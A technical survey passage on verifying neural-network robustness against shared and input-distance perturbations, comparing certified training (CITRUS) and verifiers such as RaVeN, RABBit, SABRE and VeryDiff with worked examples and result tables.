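CITRUS leaves out the image's own attack vᵢ because a perturbation that fools only one image is of little use to a universal attacker. A perturbation that fools both image i and another image is also an attack on that other image, and the remaining boxes are meant to represent such attacks. The boxes cover only some of them, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the network is robust, and a verifier still has to certify it after training.

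Xu and Singh compared CITRUS with three methods that train against separate perturbations: IBP and the newer SABR and TAPS. They certified the networks on sets of five test images, using a modified version of Zeng and colleagues' verifier. For the earlier methods, the table shows the best result in each column, so the two results may come from different methods. TinyImageNet is a larger collection of small photographs.

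| Dataset and limit | Ordinary accuracy, best earlier | Ordinary accuracy, CITRUS | Certified accuracy, best earlier | Certified accuracy, CITRUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.23% | 99.27% | 98.65% | 98.41% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.75% | 99.04% | 95.37% | 95.61% |
| CIFAR10, 2/255 | 79.76% | 83.45% | 66.62% | 66.98% |
| CIFAR10, 8/255 | 52.82% | 63.12% | 41.57% | 39.88% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28.98% | 35.62% | 24.71% | 26.27% |

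CITRUS mainly improves ordinary accuracy, by up to 10.3 points, and changes certified accuracy by less than 2 points in either direction. The gain comes from leaving each image's own attack out of training. Putting it back on CIFAR10 with a limit of 8/255 lowered ordinary accuracy from 63.12% to 50.24% and raised certified accuracy by only 0.18 points.

By contrast, the best method that trained on universal attacks without computing bounds reached 94.91% ordinary accuracy on the same task but only 1.51% certified accuracy. The certified accuracy may be low partly because the verifier's bounds are loose, since these networks were not trained to keep them tight.

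Sets of five images give a cautious estimate of worst-case accuracy on larger sets. All 50 images in a larger set must share one perturbation, whereas ten groups of five can each have a different one, so the true worst-case accuracy on the 50 images is at least the average over the ten groups.

CITRUS is slow to train because it processes four boxes per image, while SABR processes one. On CIFAR10 with a limit of 8/255, training took 1,185 minutes, compared with 238 minutes for SABR on the same hardware. That is about five times as long, although Xu and Singh report a factor of 4.21. Certifying a network on the CIFAR10 test set took another 11 hours, or about 20 seconds for each set of five images.

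A network trained this way may still be vulnerable to perturbations tailored to a single image, and Xu and Singh warn that the weaker guarantee could create a false sense of security where such attacks are possible. This vulnerability also suggests that cross-execution bounds would be especially useful for these networks, because separate analyses cannot certify an image that has its own successful attack. Xu and Singh's experiments did not compare linked and separate verification, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

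### Network sizes in 2026

The 64-neuron limit for exact global robustness verification dates from 2022, and RACoon's times from 2024. In August 2026, Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on networks with 305 to 9,518 neurons, allowing between seven minutes and two hours per property. SABRE first runs the RaVeN analysis, which used less than a tenth of the allowed time on average in the cases it could prove.

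The 9,518 neurons are not a direct advance over the 5,824 that Wang and colleagues reached in 2022. For image classifiers, Fukuda and colleagues let each pixel vary by only 2/256 to 12/256 around a chosen image, while the earlier tests covered the entire input domain. A smaller region leaves fewer ReLUs unstable and makes the relaxations tighter.

For shared perturbations, RACoon handled networks with up to 2.5 million weights. Banerjee and Singh say that it does not scale to networks trained on larger datasets such as ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs.

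## When does tracking differences gain little or nothing?

A difference bound widens as the permitted distance between the inputs grows, while subtracting single-run ranges gives the same bound at any distance. Beyond some distance, subtraction therefore gives the tighter bound, and we can calculate that distance in the one-input example.

### The crossover

Let x and x̂ lie in [0, 1], at most d apart. With d in place of 0.1, the earlier calculation gives

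Δo = Δh₁ − Δh₂ ≤ −0.5Δx + 0.5d ≤ d

and by symmetry Δo lies in [−d, d]. Subtracting the exact single-run ranges gives ±0.5 for every d. The true limit is d or 0.5, whichever is smaller.

| Distance d | True limit | Difference bound | Subtracting exact ranges | Linear program, only inputs linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ±0.1 | ±0.1 | ±0.5 | ±0.3 |
| 0.3 | ±0.3 | ±0.3 | ±0.5 | ±0.4 |
| 0.5 | ±0.5 | ±0.5 | ±0.5 | ±0.5 |
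| 0.8 | ±0.5 | ±0.8 | ±0.5 | ±0.5 |
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1 | ±0.5 | ±0.5 |

The difference bound is exact for d ≤ 0.5, and subtraction is exact for d ≥ 0.5. At d = 1 the difference bound is twice as wide as the exact bound, because it allows the output to keep falling at its steepest rate from 0 to 1.

A verifier should intersect the two bounds, which in this example gives the exact bound at every distance. This adds almost no computation, since the verifier already needs the single-run ranges to determine which ReLUs are stable. It can also intersect the bounds at hidden neurons, where Δz must lie in both [l, u] and [a − b̂, b − â]. Doing so before drawing the lines for Δh tightens the relaxation. A linear program with both kinds of constraint gives the true limit in every row of the table.

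With DeepPoly's default lower line, subtracting the two runs' bounds gives ±1, so the difference bound is better at every distance below 1. A more precise single-run verifier narrows that range.

When a verifier compares two networks on the same input, the difference between their weights takes the place of d. Teuber and colleagues measured its effect on small networks that distinguish two varieties of rice. When the absolute weight differences added up to less than 20, the difference zonotope made proofs more than 100 times faster in the median. The best results were for totals below 100.

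### Growth through the layers

In a deep network, a small input distance can still lead to a wide difference bound. Suppose the verifier stores only numeric ranges and knows no ReLU states. Let r⁽ⁱ⁾ be the list of limits on |Δh| in layer i, and let |W| be the matrix W with every weight replaced by its absolute value. Because Δz = WΔh and a ReLU never stretches a distance,

r⁽ⁱ⁾ = |W⁽ⁱ⁾| r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾

Every r⁽⁰⁾ equals ε, so the limits on the output difference are ε times the row sums of |W⁽ᴸ⁾| ⋯ |W⁽¹⁾|.

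The difference ranges give a Lipschitz bound. A Lipschitz constant of a network is a number K such that the outputs never differ by more than K times the distance between the inputs. A crude way to find one is to multiply together the largest row sum of each of |W⁽¹⁾|, …, |W⁽ᴸ⁾|. The difference ranges give a K that is never larger than this product, but the main weakness of both methods is that they ignore the input region and the constants b, so they assume that every ReLU could pass every change at full size and that no two changes cancel.

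Linear bounds recover some of the cancellation. Take two weighted sums with one ReLU layer between them, and compare three cases for the limits on Δz⁽²⁾. In each case, the limit for a neuron is ε times the sum of its row in the matrix shown:

- numeric ranges, no known states: |W⁽²⁾| |W⁽¹⁾|
- linear bounds, all ReLUs unstable: ½(|W⁽²⁾| |W⁽¹⁾| + |W⁽²⁾W⁽¹⁾|)
- all ReLUs active: |W⁽²⁾W⁽¹⁾|

The middle case follows from the two parallel lines that bound Δh, which lie within 0.5u of 0.5Δz. The 0.5Δz terms keep their signs and can cancel, but the verifier has to add up the errors of size 0.5u without cancellation. In the two-input example of Wang and colleagues, where W⁽²⁾ = (1, −1) and ε = 0.1, the limits are ±0.3 with numeric ranges and ±0.25 with linear bounds. They would be ±0.2 if the constants kept both ReLUs active. An inactive ReLU helps even more because it removes its neuron from the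 product.

The gap widens quickly with depth. The table gives the approximate limit on a difference neuron, in multiples of ε, for layers of 100 neurons in which every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, with random signs.

| Weighted sum | Numeric ranges | Linear bounds, all unstable | All active |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 100 | 54 | 8 |
| Third | 1,000 | 292 | 8 |

Linear bounds cut the growth per layer from a factor of 10 to about 5.4, and knowing the states nearly stops the growth. The numbers will differ for a real network because trained weights are not random.

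The verifier knows fewer ReLU states when the input region is larger. Fukuda and colleagues varied the share of inputs that could change and counted unstable ReLUs across two copies of a network, which had 2,068 ReLUs in total. An average of 17 ReLUs were unstable when an eighth of the inputs could change, and 406 when all of them could. Difference bounds are therefore closest to a plain Lipschitz bound for global robustness over a large region.

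Single-run ranges grow with the weights too, but unstable ReLUs shrink them. If z ranges over [−r, r], then h ranges over [0, r], so subtracting the ranges of two runs gives ±2r before the ReLU and only ±r after it. The range of a difference neuron does not shrink at an unstable ReLU. If the inputs lie in [0, 1] and ε = 0.001, the range from subtraction starts out 1,000 times wider than the difference range. But if every ReLU has an input range centered on zero and the verifier uses only numeric ranges, subtraction gives the tighter bound after ten ReLU layers. For ε = 0.1, it does so after four. Intersecting the two bounds at every neuron ensures that the verifier's bounds are never looser than those from subtraction.

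Teuber and colleagues found that difference zonotopes helped less on networks with four hidden layers than on networks with two. They attribute this partly to larger weight differences and conjecture that accumulated relaxation errors also contributed. They advise anyone who plans to verify such comparisons to make networks wider instead of deeper.

### Output distance and predicted labels

Even a tight bound on the difference between two runs' outputs may not be enough to determine whether they predict the same label. Suppose a network's two outputs are (1.01, 1) in one run and (1, 1.01) in the other. The outputs are almost equal, but the predicted labels differ. Outputs of (5, 1) and (50, 1) give the same label despite being far apart.

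Let m be the first label's output minus the second's, and suppose the verifier has proved that m and m̂ differ by at most D. If the first run predicts the first label, all we know is that m ≥ 0, so

m̂ ≥ m − D ≥ −D

This rules out a negative m̂ only when D is zero. Halving a nonzero D halves the bound on output distance, but the proof still can't rule out a negative m̂.

Teuber and colleagues ran VeryDiff with and without its difference zonotope on both kinds of property. They compared original networks with versions from which they or earlier researchers had removed neurons or weights. The table shows how many properties VeryDiff proved within two minutes each. A speedup below 1 means the difference zonotope slowed the proofs.

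| Networks | Property | Proved with difference zonotope | Proved without | Median speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Output distance | 150 | 149 | 0.8 |
| MNIST, pruned | Output distance | 352 | 23 | 0.9 |
| MNIST, pruned and retrained | Output distance | 484 | 106 | 5.1 |
| MNIST, pruned | Same label | 885 | 895 | 0.8 |
| MNIST, pruned and retrained | Same label | 1,401 | 1,433 | 0.8 |

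For labels, the difference zonotope slightly lowered the number of proofs. Computing it takes time that VeryDiff could otherwise use to split the input region more finely. The ACAS Xu networks in the first row have only five inputs, so splitting the region takes little compute, and VeryDiff could prove nearly every property without tracking differences.

Teuber and colleagues consider the result for labels a fundamental limitation of tracking differences, whatever form the bounds take. The argument depends on the range of the margin difference including values that favor the wrong label, which they call likely. There can still be exceptions after splitting. For example, on a piece of the region where m is at least 1, a bound of D = 0.5 proves agreement. But the ordinary range of m̂ will often be enough to prove it there, and the experiments fit that explanation.

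### How confidence thresholds change this

A confidence threshold above 0.5 gives the proof a distance from the decision boundary that it otherwise lacks. Teuber and colleagues require the second network to agree only when the first has confidence of at least τ. As in TwoSafe's asymmetric property, the first network's label then leads by at least t = ln(τ/(1 − τ)). The labels agree whenever the difference bound D is below t, so a tighter D can make the proof succeed. The value of t is 0 for τ = 0.5, about 0.4 for τ = 0.6 and about 4.6 for τ = 0.99.

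On the networks for particle collisions at CERN, VeryDiff proved 70 such properties both with and without the difference zonotope, with a ten-minute limit. VeryDiff proved seven more only with the difference zonotope, at thresholds τ from 0.9 to 0.9999, and three more only without it, all at τ = 0.9999999. For one small network and τ = 0.9, the proof took 300 seconds with the difference zonotope. Without it, VeryDiff made four times as many splits in ten minutes and covered only 19% of the input region.

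The advantage disappears at very high thresholds because few inputs qualify, and single-run ranges are usually enough for those. Teuber and colleagues conjecture that the speedup is largest at a threshold between 0.5 and 0.9, but they tested none between those values.

The same condition links the threshold to the input distance in global robustness. In the activity-recognition results of Athavale and colleagues, a tenfold increase in ε raised the lowest proved τ for the asymmetric property from 0.6 to 0.99. The corresponding t rose about elevenfold, from 0.4 to 4.6, roughly as expected if D grows in proportion to ε. However, the agreement may be partly luck, because they tried no thresholds below 0.6 or between 0.9 and 0.99.

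### Shared perturbations

k-UAP accuracy also concerns labels, but here linking the runs can work without a threshold, because the attacker must fool several images at once. What matters is whether the perturbations that fool one image help against the others.

If a single-run verifier proves every image robust, the k-UAP accuracy is 100% and joint analysis cannot improve it. Otherwise, joint analysis can improve the result only for the images that are still unproved. On the largest MNIST network that Banerjee and Singh tested, separate analysis already certified 81.5%, so a joint method could add at most 18.5 points, and RACoon added 10.

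There is also nothing to gain from the link itself when the images are vulnerable in the same direction. Suppose v lies in [−1, 1] and the margins are

m₁ = 0.5 + v,  m₂ = 0.4 + v

At v = −1 both are negative, so the network misclassifies both images. Analyzing the images separately gives two possible errors, which is correct. The same holds for any number of images if one perturbation fools every image that can be fooled. The exact k-UAP accuracy is then the share of images that are robust on their own.

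RACoon's formula G shows the same thing for linear bounds. If the coefficients Aᵢ[d] of all runs have the same sign at every coordinate d, nothing cancels, and

G = Σᵢ λᵢ(cᵢ − ε‖Aᵢ‖₁)

This is an average of the separate bounds, which can't exceed the best of them.

When two photographs of the same digit are nearly identical, the differences between their runs are tiny at every neuron, and a verifier can bound them very tightly. These bounds are ideal for global robustness, which concerns output distance, but close to useless for a shared perturbation, because a perturbation that fools one photograph will probably fool the other. Difference bounds help with shared perturbations when they show that a perturbation has opposite effects on the two images, as the known signs of Δh₁ and Δh₂ did for the inputs (14, 11) and (11, 14).

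In Banerjee and Singh's tests, linking the inputs with fixed slopes gained nothing over separate analysis on three of the 14 networks for k-UAP accuracy, and on two of the six for Hamming distance. RACoon raised the certified accuracy on the same three networks by 10 to 22 points, so the fixed linear bounds had been too loose to certify many images that were safe. The lack of gain therefore does not mean that the images in those tests were vulnerable in the same direction.

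Running a universal attack before the verifier's compute-intensive steps can help distinguish the two explanations. If the attack finds one perturbation that makes the network misclassify seven of ten images, no sound verifier can certify a worst-case accuracy above 30% on those images, however it links the runs.

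## How much of the remaining gap does splitting into cases close?

When a verifier can't prove a property and an attack can't refute it, the property remains undecided. The slack at unstable ReLUs may be all that prevents a proof, and verifiers for single runs remove it with branch and bound:

1. Bound the problem. If the bound proves the property, this problem is finished.
2. Otherwise, take the inputs at which the relaxation reaches its worst value and run the network on them. If they violate the property, stop, because it is false.
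3. Otherwise, split the problem in two, usually by assuming z ≤ 0 at some unstable ReLU in one part and z ≥ 0 in the other.
4. Treat each part as a new problem and go back to step 1. When no parts remain, the property holds.

Splitting a ReLU makes it stable in both parts, so it no longer needs a relaxation. Once the verifier has split every unstable ReLU, the network is linear within each part and a linear program bounds it exactly, so the method is complete given enough time. But the number of parts can grow exponentially. Verifiers tighten their bounds again after each split to slow this growth (*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, 2026).

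Splitting the input region is an alternative, and TwoSafe, the zonotope tool of Athavale and colleagues, does a version of this. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) argues that input splitting is often inadequate for large networks, where the unstable ReLUs offer many more possible splits than the inputs do. The same paper introduced BaBSR, a rule that scores each ReLU and splits the one with the highest score. According to *Fast and Complete* (2020), the score estimates how much splitting that ReLU would tighten the bound.

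A small network shows what splitting can do for a relational property. Let x and x̂ lie in [−1, 1], at most 0.1 apart, and let

o = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

This network outputs x, so the output difference is at most 0.1. A linear program with the difference constraints gives a looser bound of 0.2, because it allows the first ReLU's output to rise by 0.1 while the second's falls by 0.1. Fixing the sign of x determines which ReLU is active in the first run, and fixing the sign of x̂ does the same for the second run. In each of the four resulting cases, the linear program gives the exact bound of 0.1.

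### RABBit

RABBit (Suresh et al., 2024) applies branch and bound to shared perturbations. It splits ReLUs within individual runs and uses two procedures called strong bounding and strong branching.

Strong bounding takes a group of runs and tries to prove that no shared perturbation fools the network on all of them. It treats the n copies of the network as one large network and uses BaBSR-style scores to choose ReLUs from any of the copies. In each part, it computes a bound like RACoon's formula G, with extra variables for the assumptions that define the part. If a part assumes z ≥ 0, for example, then

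m ≥ m − βz for every β ≥ 0

and back-substituting the right side gives a new linear bound on the margin m that depends on β. RABBit then tunes the slopes α, the multipliers β and the weights λ together by gradient ascent, with 20 steps per part. If the result is at least zero in every part, the network classifies at least one image in the group correctly under any permitted v.

The drawback is that the total number of parts is the product of the number of cases in each run. Suppose there are four runs and the verifier has time to check 256 parts. If it splits the runs together and evenly, each run gets only four cases, since 4⁴ = 256. Splitting each run separately would allow 64 cases per run.

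Strong branching therefore splits each run separately. It starts from linear bounds m(v) ≥ A·v + c that RACoon has already tuned for groups of runs, keeps the coefficients A, and uses branch and bound to raise only the constant c. If a part has its own bound A′·v + c′, then within that part

m(v) − A·v ≥ c′ − ε‖A′ − A‖₁

and the lowest such value over all parts can replace c. Take the margin m(v) = ReLU(v + 0.5) − ReLU(v) with v in [−1, 1]. A lower line of slope 0.5 for the first ReLU gives m ≥ −0.25. For v ≤ 0 the second ReLU is off, so m ≥ 0, and for v ≥ 0 the margin is exactly 0.5. The constant therefore rises from −0.25 to 0. However many parts the verifier explores, it ends up with one line, which keeps the final MILP small. The cross-run information is in the coefficients.

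RABBit combines both results in a MILP that counts the correctly classified images. The raised linear bounds enter it as constraints on v. For each group S that strong bounding has proved, RABBit adds

Σ qᵢ ≥ 1, summed over the runs i in S

where qᵢ = 1 means that the network classifies image i correctly. The verifier remains incomplete, because the MILP has only these linear bounds and group results to work with, and the time limit restricts how many groups RABBit can examine.

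### Splitting and linking in RABBit's results

Suresh and colleagues tested RABBit on nine MNIST and CIFAR10 networks, using ten sets of 50 images for each. Every method had up to 50 minutes per set. The table shows certified accuracies averaged over the nine networks, calculated from their results.

| | Without splitting | With splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Each run separately | 55.0% (α-CROWN) | 68.8% (α,β-CROWN) |
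| Runs analyzed together | 57.6% (RACoon) | 73.2% (RABBit) |

RABBit certified 4.8 to 30 percentage points more than RACoon, but most of this gain comes from splitting alone. α,β-CROWN, which splits into cases but ignores the shared perturbation, beat RACoon on all nine networks. Joint analysis added 2.6 points without splitting and 4.4 with it, so neither technique appears to replace the other. The comparison with RACoon is somewhat unfair because RACoon finishes early and cannot use the remaining time.

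Two other single-run verifiers that split cases, MNBaB and GCP-CROWN, did better than α,β-CROWN on some networks. RABBit beat the best single-run verifier for each network by 0.6 to 4.8 points, with an average of 2.9. Strong bounding and strong branching averaged 72.4% and 72.2% on their own, so combining them added about one point.

RaVeN's linear program grows too large for 50 images, so Suresh and colleagues compared it with RABBit on sets of five.

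| Network | Perturbation limit | RaVeN | RACoon | RABBit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DiffAI | 0.13 | 66% | 63% | 82% |
| MNIST, SABR | 0.15 | 51% | 50% | 66% |
| MNIST, CITRUS | 0.14 | 82% | 80% | 89% |
| CIFAR10, SABR | 4/255 | 48% | 48% | 55% |
| CIFAR10, CITRUS | 2/255 | 79% | 78% | 82% |

RABBit certified 3 to 16 points more than RaVeN. The paper lists a gain of 19 points for the first network, but that is the gain over RACoon. RaVeN matched or slightly exceeded RACoon on all five networks, which suggests that its difference constraints help slightly more than joint tuning when there are few enough runs to use them. RABBit does not use difference constraints.

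### Splitting on the sign of a difference

SABRE, a 2026 verifier by Fukuda and colleagues, splits on difference neurons instead. It targets global robustness and starts with the RaVeN analysis of the whole problem. If that fails, it chooses a difference neuron whose range [l, u] contains zero and splits the problem into two cases, Δz ≤ 0 and Δz ≥ 0. Both constraints are linear, so SABRE adds each one to the linear program over both runs for that case.

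After the split, Δz has a known sign in each part, so the simpler bounds between 0 and Δz replace the two sloping lines. A single split therefore removes all of the slack at that neuron.

In Wang and colleagues' two-input network, whose inputs are at most 0.1 apart, DiffPoly bounds Δz₃ = Δh₁ − Δh₂ by 0.25, while the true limit is 0.2. Since Δz₁ = Δx₁ + 0.5Δx₂ and Δz₂ = −0.5Δx₁ + Δx₂, splitting on the sign of Δz₁ yields

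Δz₃ ≤ Δz₁ − 0.5Δz₂ + 0.075 = 1.25Δx₁ + 0.075 ≤ 0.2 if Δz₁ ≥ 0

and a limit of about 0.14 if Δz₁ ≤ 0. One split therefore closes the entire gap.

In global robustness, swapping the two runs turns one half of this split into the other, so after the first split it is enough to prove one half. SABRE's published algorithm still puts both in its queue. The same symmetry weakens an example that Fukuda and colleagues use to motivate their method. They report that in a tiny network, splitting an individual neuron narrows the output difference to [−0.15, 0.15], while splitting a difference neuron narrows it to [−0.067, 0.15]. If both inputs come from the same region, the second interval can describe only one of the two halves. The other half must then have the range [−0.15, 0.067], so together they allow [−0.15, 0.15], the same range as splitting an individual neuron.

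### Why sign splits may not be enough

Even after a sign split, Δh can lie anywhere between 0 and Δz, so SABRE can split every difference neuron and still fail to prove a true property.

For example, splitting on the sign of Δx does not tighten the bound on Δo for the network o = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). If Δx ≥ 0, the first ReLU's output difference is between 0 and Δx, and the second's is between −Δx and 0, so the bound on Δo is 2Δx, or 0.2, the same as before the split. No difference neurons remain to split, and only splitting the individual ReLUs lowers the bound to 0.1.

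Fukuda and colleagues acknowledge that SABRE is incomplete. They argue that a reasonably difficult problem has more difference neurons than the verifier can split in the available time, so the verifier should spend that time on the splits that tighten the bounds most.

### Choosing a difference neuron

SABRE extends BaBSR's scores to difference neurons. It uses the dual of the linear program, which, like back-substitution, expresses the output bound as a sum with separate terms for each neuron. Suppose Δh has the coefficient D in an upper bound on the output difference. Replacing Δh by its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of D, adds the constant

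|D| · (−lu)/(u − l)

to the bound. A sign split removes this constant and changes the slope of the line to 0 or 1. The split may also reveal that a ReLU in one of the runs is stable, which changes the terms containing the network's constants b. SABRE adds up the changes at the neuron itself and splits the candidate with the largest estimated improvement. It has already computed all of these terms, so scoring a candidate takes constant time.

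Candidates with equal scores can tighten the bound by different amounts. In Wang and colleagues' network, Δz₁ and Δz₂ both range over [−0.15, 0.15] and have coefficients of the same size, so each contributes a constant of 0.075 and they score the same. Yet splitting on Δz₁ lowers the bound from 0.25 to 0.2, while splitting on Δz₂ leaves it at 0.25 unless the verifier also recomputes the range of Δz₁, and even then the bound falls only to 0.24.

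This is because the constant measures the slack at Δz = 0, and the worst case may lie elsewhere. Here the worst case occurs at Δx₁ = 0.1 and Δx₂ = −0.1. At that point, Δz₂ = −0.15 is at the end of its interval, where the relaxation has no slack to remove. Δz₁ = 0.05 is inside its interval, and the line there is 0.05 too high.

Simulating the splits would distinguish the two neurons. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a single-run rule of this kind, FSB, which selects a few ReLUs by their BaBSR scores and simulates a split on each before choosing one. SABRE uses only the scores.

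### Results on 817 problems

Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 global robustness problems from five benchmarks. These include the ACAS Xu networks, a fully connected and a convolutional network for MNIST, and a network for GTSRB, a collection of traffic sign photographs. The time limit was 7 minutes for ACAS Xu, 10 minutes for MNIST, and 30 minutes to 2 hours for CIFAR10 and GTSRB. SABRE's column includes only problems that RaVeN did not solve.

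| Benchmark | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 121 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 71 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 106 |
| CIFAR10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 125 |
| GTSRB | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 75 |

RaVeN solved 115 problems and SABRE solved another 204, or 29% of those that remained, leaving 498 unsolved. Some of these may be false properties for which SABRE found no counterexample, but Fukuda and colleagues do not estimate how many. They also omit the output distance δ from their description of the benchmarks, so the counts can't be converted into a tighter bound.

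The additional proofs take much longer. On ACAS Xu, RaVeN used an average of 0.8% of the time limit (about 3 seconds) and SABRE used 20.5% (86 seconds). RaVeN averaged about 6 seconds on the fully connected MNIST network and 57 seconds on the convolutional one, while SABRE averaged about 138 and 396 seconds. RaVeN used just over 2% of the limit on both CIFAR10 and GTSRB, while SABRE used 47% on CIFAR10 and 39% on GTSRB.

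SABRE can examine fewer parts of a problem in the time allowed when the network is larger. It solved ACAS Xu problems using an average of 116 parts, at about 0.7 seconds each. On the convolutional MNIST network, each part took about 15 seconds, so the ten-minute limit allows only about 40. This may be why SABRE added relatively few proofs there.

### Comparison with other ways of splitting

Fukuda and colleagues also replaced SABRE's splitting rule with three others. ClasIS and DualIS both split individual ReLUs, but ClasIS ranks them by single-run scores and DualIS ranks them with SABRE's dual formula. RandRS splits randomly chosen difference neurons. Each method starts with RaVeN, and the table again counts only the additional problems solved.

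| Benchmark | ClasIS | DualIS | RandRS | SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 12 | 9 | 44 | 67 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 23 | 27 | 44 | 54 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 6 | 8 | 11 | 27 |
| CIFAR10 | 28 | 31 | 8 | 23 |
| GTSRB | 24 | 23 | 9 | 33 |

SABRE's ranking solved more problems than random choice on every benchmark. It also reduced the average time from 60% to 34% of the time limit on ACAS Xu, and from 87% to 39% on GTSRB. The reduction was smallest on CIFAR10, from 87% to 75%.

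Randomly chosen sign splits solved more problems than ranked splits of individual ReLUs on ACAS Xu and both MNIST networks, but far fewer on the color photographs of CIFAR10 and GTSRB. SABRE's lead on GTSRB therefore depends on its ranking.

ClasIS is the closest method to RABBit in these tests. Fukuda and colleagues could not run RABBit because it verifies a different property, so they adapted its strategy of splitting individual ReLUs. ClasIS lacks RABBit's joint tuning, its separate branching for each run and its final MILP. The results therefore show which splits work better for global robustness within SABRE's linear program, but they don't show which verifier is better.

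They also do not show that sign splits would improve RABBit. With a shared perturbation, the signs of the first-layer differences are already known, so only differences in deeper layers would be left to split.

Fukuda and colleagues also searched for the largest input distance each method could certify. On ACAS Xu and the fully connected MNIST network, SABRE certified a positive distance for many problems where every other method certified none. On GTSRB, SABRE and ClasIS each certified the larger distance on five problems. Across all benchmarks, SABRE's average advantage was 0.26 to 0.38 standard deviations, depending on the competitor.

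### The exception on CIFAR10

On CIFAR10, both methods that split individual ReLUs solved more problems than SABRE. Breaking the results down by permitted distance shows that the order reverses:

| Distance ε | Time limit | ClasIS | DualIS | SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 30 min | 16 | 16 | 5 |
| 2/256 | 60 min | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| 3/256 | 120 min | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Fukuda and colleagues suggest that sign splits help little when the permitted distance is small, because the ranges of the differences are then narrow. They say the reversal appears only on CIFAR10 because that network has many more unstable ReLUs than the other convolutional networks, so each sign split makes only a small local improvement.

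Their other experiments do not support the explanation based on unstable ReLUs. The test that varied the share of changeable inputs, mentioned earlier for its counts of unstable ReLUs, also compared the methods on 45 problems at each share:

| Inputs that can change | Unstable ReLUs | ClasIS | DualIS | SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 17 | 39 | 40 | 41 |
| 25% | 36 | 28 | 28 | 40 |
| 50% | 83 | 20 | 18 | 35 |
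| 100% | 406 | 15 | 17 | 24 |

SABRE was ahead in every row, and the methods were almost level when few ReLUs were unstable. The CIFAR10 results are also evidence against this explanation. In those tests, each pixel could vary by two, three or four times ε around a chosen image, so the input region grew with the distance. If the explanation were right, the additional unstable ReLUs should have hurt SABRE, but it overtook the other methods.

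The explanation based on distance is harder to judge. A smaller ε narrows the difference ranges, but the input region shrank in the same proportion, so the ranges of individual neurons narrowed too. SABRE's time limit was also four times as long at the largest distance as at the smallest.

Alternatively, a small region may leave few enough unstable ReLUs for ClasIS and DualIS to settle most of them. Those methods could then finish proofs that sign splits can't, as in the network that outputs x. This would fit both tables, but it remains a conjecture because Fukuda and colleagues don't report how many ReLUs are unstable for CIFAR10 or break down the MNIST results by distance.

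Two pairs of their test settings could separate the effect of distance from that of region size. They tested distances of 1/256 and 2/256 with pixels varying by up to 4/256, and distances of 2/256 and 3/256 with pixels varying by up to 6/256. However, they report only totals for each distance, and a fair comparison within each pair would also need equal time limits.
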